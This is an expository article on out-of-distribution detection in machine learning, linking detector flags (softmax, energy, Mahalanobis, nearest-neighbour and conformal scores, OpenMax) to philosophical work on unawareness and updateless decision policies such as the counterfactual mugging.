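# Out-of-Distribution Flags as Awareness of Unawareness

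## What are out-of-distribution flags, unawareness and updateless policies?

An out-of-distribution flag is a warning that an input to a machine-learning system looks unlike the data the system learned from. Unawareness, which logicians, economists and philosophers all study, means not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to considering it and being unsure whether it is true. An updateless policy is a plan that an agent chooses using its initial beliefs and then follows, whatever it later observes. All three ideas are relevant when a system encounters something that nobody put on its list of possibilities. A flag may warn that the input is unusual without identifying what is new, and it is not obvious what the system should then believe or whether it should keep to its plan.

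### A detector and its flag

Suppose engineers train a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes, only on photographs of cats and dogs. For each new image, the program computes a probability for "cat" and a probability for "dog", and outputs the class with the higher one. If it is given a photograph of an airplane, it will still output "cat" or "dog", because it has no third class and the two probabilities must add up to one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and point out that the program can make this error with high confidence. If the airplane has some of the features the program uses to tell cats from dogs, the program will assign a high probability to one class. Its training rewarded it for finding features that separate cats from dogs, but not for finding features that separate both from aircraft.

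In statistical terms, the training photographs come from one distribution and the airplane from another. A distribution is like a source that yields some kinds of image often, some rarely and some never. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Systems in use often receive such inputs. Li and colleagues mention medical images from another hospital's machines, lane markings in another city and speech in another accent.

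A detector is a function that scores how unfamiliar each input is and outputs a flag when the score passes a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold faces a trade-off, because catching more airplanes usually means flagging more ordinary cats too.

A flag carries very little information. Li and colleagues distinguish two ways in which inputs can depart from the training data. In a covariate shift, the style changes but the right label stays the same, as when the classifier gets a cartoon of a cat. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from training, like the airplane, so no label the program can give is correct. An odd input can also come from the training distribution itself, such as a hairless cat seen from below, which that distribution produces very rarely. A detector might flag any of these inputs, and the flag would look the same each time. Even when the input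 is an airplane, the flag doesn't give the system the concept of an airplane, and the system still has only its original two classes.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

A blurred photograph of a small furry animal might get a probability of one half for "cat" and one half for "dog". This is uncertainty, because both answers are on the list and the evidence does not settle which is right. The airplane is a different problem, because the right answer is not on the list. The economist Burkhard Schipper describes the general contrast as one between a lack of information and a lack of conception. In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) fits this contrast into an older scheme of Frank Knight's. Under risk, a person can list everything that might happen and assign a probability to each item. Under ambiguity, the list is complete but the person struggles to assign the probabilities. Under unawareness, the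 list is incomplete.

An agent is unaware of a possibility when it does not have it in mind at all, which differs from giving it a very low or zero probability. To give a possibility probability zero, an agent must have it in mind and reject it. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, uses the example of penicillin. Anyone who can entertain the thought that a certain mould has antibiotic properties can also entertain the thought that it does not, so awareness of a proposition includes awareness of its denial. A person who firmly disbelieves that the mould has these properties is therefore still aware of the possibility, whereas an eighteenth-century physician who had never connected the two ideas had no opinion to revise. The possibilities to which an agent can assign probability, including zero, make up its hypothesis space, and unawareness concerns what lies outside that space.

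An agent's awareness state is the set of propositions it can currently conceive of, and awareness growth is the addition of a new proposition to that set. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy an apartment. At first the tenant considers only whether the rent will go up. Then it occurs to the tenant that the landlord might sell, which would leave no apartment to rent at any price. Steele and Stefánsson call this expansion, because the new possibility is inconsistent with all the old ones. Next the tenant hears talk of higher interest rates, which would affect the cost of buying. They call this refinement, because it splits each old possibility into finer ones (the rent rises and interest rates rise, or the rent rises and interest rates do not). Both times, the tenant has more possibilities to consider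 but hasn't learned which will happen, and may be less sure what to do than before.

By Steele and Stefánsson's practical test, an agent is aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. A tenant who knows that landlords sell apartments, but has forgotten it for the moment, therefore counts as unaware. A stricter usage reserves "unaware" for agents who lack the concept altogether. The difference matters less for the classifier than for people, who forget things and remember them again, because the classifier has no class for airplanes that it could later recall.

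Unlike the agents in the examples so far, some agents notice their own gaps. A primary care physician examines a patient whose symptoms fit nothing she can think of, and she refers the patient to a specialist because the specialist may know of diseases she has never heard of. Schipper takes the example from work by Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo. In a later paper, *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (2022), he points out that the physician is looking for possibilities missing from her list, whereas people often consult experts to get better information about a question they already have.

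Her state of mind is called awareness of unawareness. She believes there is something she has not conceived of, but cannot say what it is. She can believe "there is some disease I have not thought of", but not "I have not thought of disease X", where X is the actual disease, because she would need to have X in mind to believe it. Ordinary logics of knowledge could not express this distinction, and Halpern and Rêgo built one that can in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*. More recently, Rathke (2026) proved in *Knowing that you do not know everything* that, under two standard assumptions about knowledge, a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything.

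A belief of this kind most likely comes from experience. The physician may have sent earlier patients to specialists and had them come back with diagnoses that were new to her. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people learn to recognise the situations in which surprises are likely, so they can expect their awareness to grow even though they can't predict what they will become aware of. They discuss solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reducing the sunlight that reaches it. Even its supporters say nobody can yet foresee its worldwide consequences. A person can reasonably expect such a scheme to have effects that no one has thought of.

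The physician's awareness grows when the specialist replies with the name of a disease that wasn't on her list. The referral itself adds nothing to the list. A detector's flag names nothing, so it can at most put a system in the physician's position before the reply arrives.

### Priors, policies and the counterfactual mugging

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent has before it makes its observations. The standard way to learn from an observation is conditioning, in which the agent removes every possibility the observation rules out and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to one. Say the tenant gives probability 0.5 to a higher rent, 0.3 to the same rent and 0.2 to a lower one, and then learns that the rent will not go up. The remaining 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.6 and 0.4, which keeps their ratio the same. Conditioning only moves probability among possibilities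 the agent has already listed, so it could never have led the tenant to consider that the landlord might sell.

A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In most accounts of rational choice, an agent updates its beliefs on what it observes, then picks the action that now looks best. An updateless agent instead uses its prior to work out which whole policy is best, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it has observed. In most situations the two procedures recommend the same action. They recommend different actions in a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov published on the online forum LessWrong, which gave the updateless approach much of its appeal.

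In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of this only after the coin has landed tails. Omega will never come back, so the agent has no reputation to protect. Should the agent pay?

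| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the prior, which gives each side of the coin a probability of one half, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. An agent that has conditioned on tails considers only the tails column, where paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. Decision theories differ over which calculation to use. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, refuses to pay, and updateless decision theory pays.

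Paying looks absurd to many people, since the coin has landed and the $10,000 is out of reach. The argument for paying starts before the toss. An agent that knew of the game in advance would want to be one that pays, and if it expected to change its mind on seeing tails, it would have reason to bind itself or even to alter its own decision procedure. An agent that keeps to the policy that is best by its prior would not change its mind in this way. Theorists call this property dynamic consistency, and it is the main reason some of them want agents to be updateless. In Nesov's set-up, the agent could not have signed a contract beforehand because it did not know there was a game, so its decision procedure has to lead it to pay without one.

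All of this depends on having a good prior. A reader of Nesov's essay replied with a counterpart to Omega called No-mega, which pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only while *p* is below about one third. An agent can make this comparison only if its prior includes both beings. If it has never conceived of No-mega, it may settle on a policy that it would have rejected had it considered that possibility. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT is short for updateless decision theory) raises a related worry about agents that keep a poor prior forever, and defends a version in which the prior can change.

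### Following a policy and revising it

An updateless policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. If an animal shelter uses the cat-and-dog classifier to file photographs, its plan might send cats to one folder, dogs to another, and any flagged image to a member of staff. When the detector flags the airplane, a staff member gets the picture. The plan has not changed, because it already had a branch for flagged images. Similarly, the updateless agent follows the "tails" branch of its plan when it hands Omega $100.

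Policy revision means replacing the plan. The shelter's staff might conclude that the camera now points at an airfield and that their filing scheme is based on a false assumption about what it sees. They would then write a new plan from different assumptions. An updateless agent is built not to do this in response to ordinary observations. If it chose a new policy each time it saw something, it would go back to refusing Omega.

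A system that carries a detector raises two questions. The first is whether a flag puts the system in the physician's position, so that it counts as awareness of unawareness. The second is whether a flag can justify an updateless agent in revising its policy. A flag can count as awareness of unawareness without justifying a revision, or justify a revision without counting as awareness of unawareness.

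The physician shows how a flag could be awareness of unawareness and still give no reason to revise a policy. She knew when she started work that there were diseases she had never heard of, so she adopted a rule of referring any patient whose symptoms she could not place. When such a patient appears, she applies the rule without revising it. Engineers who install a detector likewise expect it to raise flags, and can write a branch for them in advance. A flag could also give a reason for revision without being awareness of unawareness. A smoke alarm has no beliefs about fire or the limits of its own knowledge, yet it gives the people in the building an excellent reason to change their plans. A flag might likewise involve no belief and still be good evidence that the prior behind a policy left something out.

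## What does a detector compute when it raises a flag?

Most detectors compute their score from an already trained classifier. The cat-and-dog classifier first turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, called features, which summarise what its earlier layers have picked out. Its last layer combines the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the class probabilities. Some detectors use the probabilities, some the logits and some the features. Others use no classifier and model the images directly.

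### Scores from probabilities and logits

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, maxₖ p(k | x), where k runs over the classes and x is the input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging an input when this score is low. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also introduced the name "out-of-distribution detection". They knew that the probability is a poor measure of confidence, since their own network for reading handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. They still favored the score because unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than familiar ones, so the ranking can be useful even when the probabilities are misleading.

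Softmax depends only on the differences between logits and discards their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level. In its basic form the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)),

where fₖ(x) is the logit for class k. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector raises a flag when the negative energy, −E(x), falls below a threshold.

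Suppose the airplane photograph gets a logit of 5 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The exponentials are 148.4 and 1, and their sum is 149.4. The softmax probability of "cat" is 148.4 / 149.4, or 0.993, and the negative energy is the logarithm of 149.4, or 5.01. The table compares the airplane with two other made-up inputs.

| Input | Cat logit | Dog logit | Highest probability | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
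| Clear photograph of a cat | 9 | 4 | 0.993 | 9.01 |
| Airplane | 5 | 0 | 0.993 | 5.01 |
| Blurred photograph of a pet | 8 | 8 | 0.500 | 8.69 |

The clear cat and the airplane have the same gap between their logits, so no threshold on the softmax probability can separate them. A softmax threshold of 0.9 would flag only the blurred pet, which belongs to a familiar class, whereas a threshold of 7 on the negative energy would flag only the airplane. Liu and colleagues give a similar example with two real images. Their network was trained on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. A photograph from those classes had a top probability of 1.0 and a negative energy of 11.19, and a picture of a house number had a top probability of 0.99 and a negative energy of 7.11.

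"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that ordinary training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, which would make energy a rough guide to how common an input is. Training does not guarantee this, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged.

### Distances and densities

A network's features place each photograph at a point in a space with many dimensions, where photographs of one class tend to cluster. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, scored inputs by their distance from the nearest cluster. They averaged the features of each class to get its centre, μₖ, and estimated a single covariance matrix S, which records how widely the features vary around the centres and how they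 vary together. For an input with features z, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class k is

d²ₖ = (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

The score is the smallest distance from the input to any class centre, with its sign reversed. The covariance matrix makes distance count for less in directions where familiar inputs vary more. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 1. A photograph 3 units from the cat centre along the first feature has a squared distance of 1, but one 3 units away along the second has a squared distance of 9.

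If the features of each class follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with that covariance, this score ranks inputs by their probability density under the nearest class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption on real features and found that it failed. Their method doesn't need it. The method scales every list of features to length one, measures the distance from the new input to each training image, and takes the k-th smallest distance as the score. They used k = 50 for a training set of 50,000 images. Because the score is the distance to the 50th-nearest image, a single unusual training image, such as one of a hairless cat, cannot make every input near it look familiar.

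Both ideas remain in use. *MahaVar* (2026) describes Mahalanobis++, a recent version by Müller and Hein that also scales the features to length one so that they fit the Gaussian assumption better. *MahaVar* itself adds the variance of an input's distances to the class centres, because a familiar input should be close to one centre and much farther from the others.

A density-based detector uses a generative model instead of the classifier. Engineers train the model on the familiar images, and it assigns a density p(x) to any new image. The detector flags images whose log density is low.

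### Setting the threshold

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. Researchers, including Sun and colleagues, usually choose a threshold that lets about 95% of familiar inputs pass. This requires no unfamiliar examples, so the shelter's engineers would not need a picture of an airplane. They could take 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs kept out of training, sort them by negative energy and put the threshold just above the 50th lowest. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets its cut-off for nearest-neighbour distances in the same way, from a false-alarm rate that the user picks.

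A method called conformal inference turns this practice into a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with *n* familiar inputs that played no part in training, which they call the calibration set. When low scores mean unfamiliar, the conformal p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score as low or lower) / (n + 1).

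Suppose the shelter has 999 calibration photographs and 19 of them score no higher than the new one. The p-value is then 20 / 1,000, or 0.02, and a detector that flags p-values of 0.05 or less will flag the new photograph.

The guarantee comes from ranking the photographs by score. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any place among the 1,000. It gets a p-value of 0.05 or less only if it is among the lowest 50, which happens with probability 50 / 1,000. This holds for any network and any kind of image, and *n* does not have to be large. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives lower and upper bounds on the false-alarm rate, which is between 4.95% and 5% with 100 calibration photographs and a target of 5%.

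That rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Bates and colleagues warn that someone with an unlucky set may get too many false alarms every day they use the detector. With only 99 calibration photographs, a particular shelter's rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around 5%. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct more cautious p-values, which keep the false-alarm rate within its stated limit for a chosen share of users, such as 90%, each with their own calibration set.

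A shelter that files 10,000 ordinary photographs can expect about 500 false flags at the 5% level, and a staff member has to look at all of them. The engineers might prefer to limit the share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values and using a stricter cut-off when few of them are small. Bates and colleagues proved that it still limits this share on average with conformal p-values, even though these all depend on the same calibration set. This dependence does invalidate Fisher's test, an older way of pooling p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. At a nominal 5% level, the test's false-alarm rate reaches 20.5% when the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) extends guarantees like the one Bates and colleagues proved to inputs that are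 unusual only in their context.

The guarantee covers only familiar inputs. A detector that gave each photograph a random score would also meet it, flagging 5% of cats and dogs and 5% of airplanes.

### A test with no stated alternative

In statistical terms, the conformal detector is a significance test. Its null hypothesis is that the new input "follows the same distribution as the calibration data" (*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, 2026). A flag means the test rejects that hypothesis at the chosen level. The alternative is only that the input came from some other, unspecified distribution. The other scores in this section have the same structure when their thresholds are set from familiar data, but they lack an exact guarantee.

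A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the photograph has a 2% chance of being familiar. To calculate that probability, the engineers would need to know how often unfamiliar inputs arrive and how often the detector flags them. Suppose it flags 5% of familiar photographs and 80% of unfamiliar ones. Then 64% of flags are correct if one photograph in ten is unfamiliar, but only 14% are correct if one in a hundred is.

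Even a good density model of familiar images is not enough to determine whether an input is out-of-distribution. Li and colleagues point out that, by Bayes' rule, the chance that it is depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x). The model estimates p(x), but p(x | OOD), the density of the same image among unfamiliar inputs, can't be learned from familiar data, however much there is. If the familiar images are cats and dogs, an image can be rare among them and even rarer among unfamiliar inputs, in which case a low p(x) is no evidence of a new source.

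The choice of score still affects what a detector can catch. A Mahalanobis detector catches inputs far from every class centre well, but misses novel inputs near one. Choosing this score amounts to guessing that novel inputs will lie far from the class centres, without assigning a probability to novelty.

### Open space and the "unknown" class

Researchers in open-set recognition try to design classifiers that allow for unknown classes. In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues first formally defined the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They observed that an ordinary classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among the known classes, including regions far from any training example. If a boundary separates dogs from birds and frogs, the classifier labels everything on the dog side a dog, even a raccoon far from any dog in the training set.

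They measure this tendency by open-space risk. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere, let O be the space far from the training data, and let B be a large ball that contains O and all the training dogs. Then

open-space risk = ∫ f(x) dx over O / ∫ f(x) dx over B.

Open space risk is the share of the "dog" region that lies in open space, beyond the training data. Suppose inputs range from 0 to 100, the training data end at 10, and the classifier answers "dog" for everything above 5. The "dog" region is 95 units long and 90 of them are open space, so the risk is about 0.95. If the classifier answers "dog" only between 5 and 12, the risk falls to 2/7, or 0.29. Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as minimising a weighted sum of this risk and the error on the training data, because a classifier could avoid the risk entirely by never answering "dog".

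The integrals measure volume. Scheirer and colleagues considered assigning equal probability to every label, known or unknown, at each point of open space. But a constant density over an infinite space cannot integrate to one, so they used a ratio of volumes instead.

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed for deep networks, does output a number for "unknown". It works as follows:

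1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far those images lie from the average, and fit a Weibull curve, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.
3. For a new input, use the curve to estimate how extreme its distance from each of the top-ranked classes is.
4. Take away a corresponding share of each of those logits, with smaller deductions for lower-ranked classes, and give the total to an extra class called "unknown".
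5. Apply softmax to all the classes, including the extra one. Reject the input if "unknown" comes out on top or if the winning probability is too low.

The airplane in the earlier example has logits of 5 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". If training cats average 9 and 3, the airplane is 5 units from that average. If the curve and the ranking together remove 60% of its cat logit, the logits become 2 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 3 for "unknown". Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 0.71 and "cat" 0.26.

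Bendale and Boult proved that a threshold on this number limits open-space risk. It is less clear what the 0.71 is a probability of, because it is computed entirely from the logits of known classes and doesn't account for how often unknown classes occur or what they look like. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) therefore calls it a "pseudo-probability".

### Models that give novelty a probability

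Statisticians call the chance that the next item will belong to an unseen class the missing mass, and they have long had ways to estimate it. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of classes seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a shelter has taken in 200 animals and six species have turned up only once, the estimated chance that the next animal will be of a new species is 6 / 200, or 3%. The reasoning is that if the 200 arrivals were shuffled into a random order, the last animal would be new to the shelter exactly when its species appears only once among the 200, which has a 6 / 200 chance of happening.

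The Chinese restaurant process builds the same possibility into a Bayesian prior. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time and join an occupied table or start a new one, and each table stands for a class. After *n* customers, the next one joins a table with nₖ customers with probability nₖ / (n + a) and starts a new table with probability a / (n + a), where *a* is a number the modeller chooses. With 120 cats, 78 dogs and *a* = 2, the next animal is a cat with probability 0.60, a dog with probability 0.39 and something new with probability 0.01.

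The model can then update on a photograph by multiplying each of these weights by the density of the image under that class. For the new class, the modeller has to supply a base distribution, which describes how members of an unseen class might look on average. Suppose the airplane has a density of 0.0001 among cats, 0.00001 among dogs and 0.01 under the base distribution. The products are 120 × 0.0001 = 0.012, 78 × 0.00001 = 0.0008 and 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. After division by their sum, the new class has a probability of 0.61. This is a true posterior probability, but it requires the modeller to put numbers on both the frequency and the appearance of things that nobody has seen. Decision theorists call an entry like the new class a catch-all, because it covers whatever the list leaves out without naming it.

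These models also concern a different event from the one a conformal detector tests for. Under them, the next animal comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and a first ostrich is a rare product of that source. The conformal null hypothesis would be true of the ostrich, so a flag would be a false alarm. If someone moved the camera to an airfield, the null hypothesis would be false, and the 3% estimate from the shelter's records would no longer apply.

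### Training on sample outliers

Engineers can also show a network examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. In outlier exposure, they add a second term to the training loss:

loss = error on familiar images + α × (distance of the predictions on outliers from an even split).

The second term rewards the network for giving "cat" and "dog" one half each when it sees an outlier, and α sets the term's weight. Liu and colleagues similarly use energy, penalising the network when a familiar image's energy is above one limit or an outlier's is below another. They took their outliers from a collection of 80 million small images from the web.

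Training with outliers gives the detector a specific alternative to the familiar set. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, under ideal training, the energy score is equivalent to the probability that an image came from the familiar set rather than the outlier set. If the two energy limits are −10 and −4, an image certain to be from the familiar set has an energy of −10, one certain to be an outlier has −4, and one with an even chance of being either has −7. The score therefore conveys a probability, which a plain flag does not, but "unfamiliar" now means "like the outliers in the training set".

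A network trained with chairs and buildings as outliers learns to separate pets from chairs and buildings. It will flag a hamster only if the same features happen to set hamsters apart. Li and colleagues tested this on a network with classes for keyboards and porcupines and an extra "unseen" class made of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but the network had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

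### Language and vision-language models

Many current detectors use models trained on both images and text. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how models such as CLIP convert pictures and phrases into points in one shared space, where a picture of a cat lies near the words "a photo of a cat". An engineer can then make a classifier by typing in class names, without further training. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) describes three detectors of this kind. MCM scores an image by how well it matches the listed names. NegLabel adds negative labels, which are words for things outside the list, and gives a lower score to an image that matches them better than the listed names. InterNeg uses distances between images and text to refine the choice of negative labels.

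Other methods use a language model to generate the outliers. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes EOE, in which a language model writes descriptions of objects that might appear, and extends the idea to models that also process images. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists a related method that generates "peer classes", which are derived from the meanings of the familiar labels but are not among them.

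Text generators have no short list of classes to start from. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news articles that receives a cooking recipe. The paper's detector combines information from individual tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes, into a score for the whole text. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) instead treat each choice of the next token as a classification over the whole vocabulary, to adapt scores designed for image classifiers. They use these scores to detect false statements in the model's reasoning, so a flag from their detector is a warning about the answer and may be only weak evidence that the question was unfamiliar.

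Negative labels let a detector report the word that matched best along with its warning. If that word is "airplane", the system already had the concept of an airplane, and the flag means only that the image falls outside the categories it was supposed to use. An object that nobody has a word for would still get its score from its resemblance to the category names and the negative labels.

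## How well does a flag track real novelty?

An input can be new to a system in two ways. It can look unlike the training data, or its correct answer can lie outside the system's hypothesis space, so that every answer the system can give is wrong. The airplane is new to the cat-and-dog classifier in both ways, but either can occur without the other.

| | Right answer is in the hypothesis space | Right answer is missing |
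|---|---|---|
| Looks like the training data | An ordinary cat | A wolf pup that looks exactly like a husky puppy |
| Looks unlike the training data | A cat under a red heat lamp | An airplane |

A detector works from the appearance of the input, so it can only separate the rows of this table. It may well flag the cat under the heat lamp, even though "cat" is already on the classifier's list. It will not flag the wolf pup, even though the classifier has no class for wolves and will label it a dog.

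The same thing happens to people. A physician in a cold country may have read about malaria without ever treating it, so her first case is unlike anything she has seen in her practice, but malaria is well within her hypothesis space. Another patient has a cough and fever caused by a virus that nobody has described. The symptoms look ordinary, so she has no reason to make a referral. A detector cannot flag an unconceived cause that leaves no trace in the input.

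### Novelty for the world, the observation and the agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define novelty separately for the world, for the observation that reaches an agent and for the agent itself. They assume a record E of every world state the agent has experienced, whether or not the agent remembers it, and a function D that measures how much two states differ for the task at hand. A state w′ is a world novelty when

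min D(w, w′) > δ, where w ranges over E,

which means that it differs from everything in the record by more than a threshold δ. An observation novelty passes the same kind of test after the agent's sensors have turned the states into observations. An agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or puts it in a state reserved for novel inputs. A detector's flag is an agent novelty.

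Boult and colleagues also name the possible mismatches between these. The wolf pup is an imperceptible novelty, because the world contains something new but the photograph does not show it. If the detector does not flag the airplane and the classifier labels it "cat", the airplane is an ignored novelty. A transmission error that garbles a picture of a familiar cat produces a faux novelty, because only the observation is new.

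Boult and colleagues define novelty by comparing an input with past experience, without referring to a hypothesis space. A physician's first malaria patient therefore counts as novel even if she already knows the disease. Their concept of agent novelty is closer to unawareness because it involves a failure to find a match, but it excludes cases where the agent finds a wrong match. If a classifier confidently labels an airplane as a cat, the airplane doesn't count as an agent novelty, even though the classifier has no correct label for it.

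Tying novelty to one agent's history also has a drawback for anyone who wants to rank agents. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) points out that two agents can then face the "same" novelty only if their earlier experiences were identical, and defines novelty by changes to the environment instead. The drawback matters less when asking whether a particular system has met something it could not represent, because the answer depends on that system anyway.

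### Novelty and error

Something can be new without doing harm. Boult and colleagues demonstrate this with CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They changed the simulated physics without updating the agent's internal model. Moderate changes to gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of the pushes did not hurt a near-optimal agent's performance. A steady sideways force on the cart did, because it changed which push was the right one.

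Researchers disagree about whether a detector should find new classes, as earlier work aimed to do, or inputs on which the classifier fails, as some later work does. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call out-of-distribution detection "notoriously ill-defined" for this reason in *ImageNet-OOD* (2024). Guérin, Delmas and colleagues had argued for judging detectors by how well they catch failures in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023). They found that excellent results on novelty tests can give a false impression of safety, and that such tests do not identify the detector that catches the most errors. A classifier may label the cat under the heat lamp correctly and get a blurred photograph of an ordinary dog wrong. New classes matter more for questions about unawareness, because the system already has the class that the blurred dog belongs to.

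### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes gives no sound basis for detecting new ones. Distance scores measure how unusual an input's features are, and scores based on probabilities or logits measure how unsure the network is about which familiar label to give. Neither kind of score measures whether the input comes from a different source, so a detector can miss inputs from a new source and flag inputs from the familiar one.

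One test of distance scores used a small network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When the network was shown photographs of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because its training had never required it to tell the two apart. A distance-based detector, the Mahalanobis detector, reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC, the usual measure in this field, is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a more unfamiliar score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and coin-flipping gives 0.5.

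Larger networks had the same problem. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a linear classifier on their features for both familiar and novel images, an advantage no real detector has. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two groups on difficult test sets, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That is a little too strong, because a non-linear classifier might extract more from the same features, but a detector that has never been given a novel example is unlikely to do better than the oracle.

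Much of the remaining error came from features irrelevant to the novelty being detected. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed novel images to find those directions, and the ones that helped on one set of novel images made the detector worse on two others.

Scores based on the network's uncertainty failed in a different way. Many photographs in ImageNet, the familiar source, show objects from several classes, so the network is rightly unsure which label to give. The scores separated these from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were as confident about photographs of striped patterns, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes, as about familiar images. Across 14 networks and three sets of novel images, a softmax threshold that passed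 95% of familiar images also passed 66.5% of the novel ones. The energy score and two others passed more than 60%.

Li and colleagues found similar results with text, using a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, about 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset built on image captions went unflagged, as did between 83% and 88% of examples from one built on Wikipedia questions. The caption dataset uses the same three answers as the training data, so its pairs resemble the cat under the heat lamp more than the airplane, and a missed flag there does not necessarily mean the model overlooked a possibility.

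They also tested the usual remedies:

- Combining distance and uncertainty scores helped on some test sets and not on others.
- Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but it also cut the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in a new style.
- Bayesian methods measure how unsure the network is about its own parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, so detection got worse with more data.
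- Larger networks did better, but even one pre-trained on images from across the internet left an irreducible error above 5% on a set of novel classes close to the familiar ones.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, replies that the argument is compatible with a more practical complaint about badly built tests. In Balachandran's experiments, which cover 19 settings with images, documents and text, a classifier given labelled novel examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without such examples performed as well. These results support Li and colleagues' point about irrelevant features. The network often contains the information needed to recognise novelty, but an engineer who has only familiar data doesn't know where to find it.

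### What the benchmarks show

Mislabeled test images have caused some of the confusion about how well detectors work. In 2023, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein examined popular sets of "novel" images used to test ImageNet detectors and found that in some sets, more than half the images showed objects from the familiar classes. Detectors lost points for correctly treating these images as familiar. The researchers released a hand-cleaned replacement called NINCO.

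Balachandran found the opposite mistake in a test with scanned documents. A detector had an AUROC of 0.326, so it usually ranked "novel" documents as more familiar than the familiar ones. The supposedly novel documents were memos, but the training set had also included memos. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training set and trained new models, the same detector scored 0.911.

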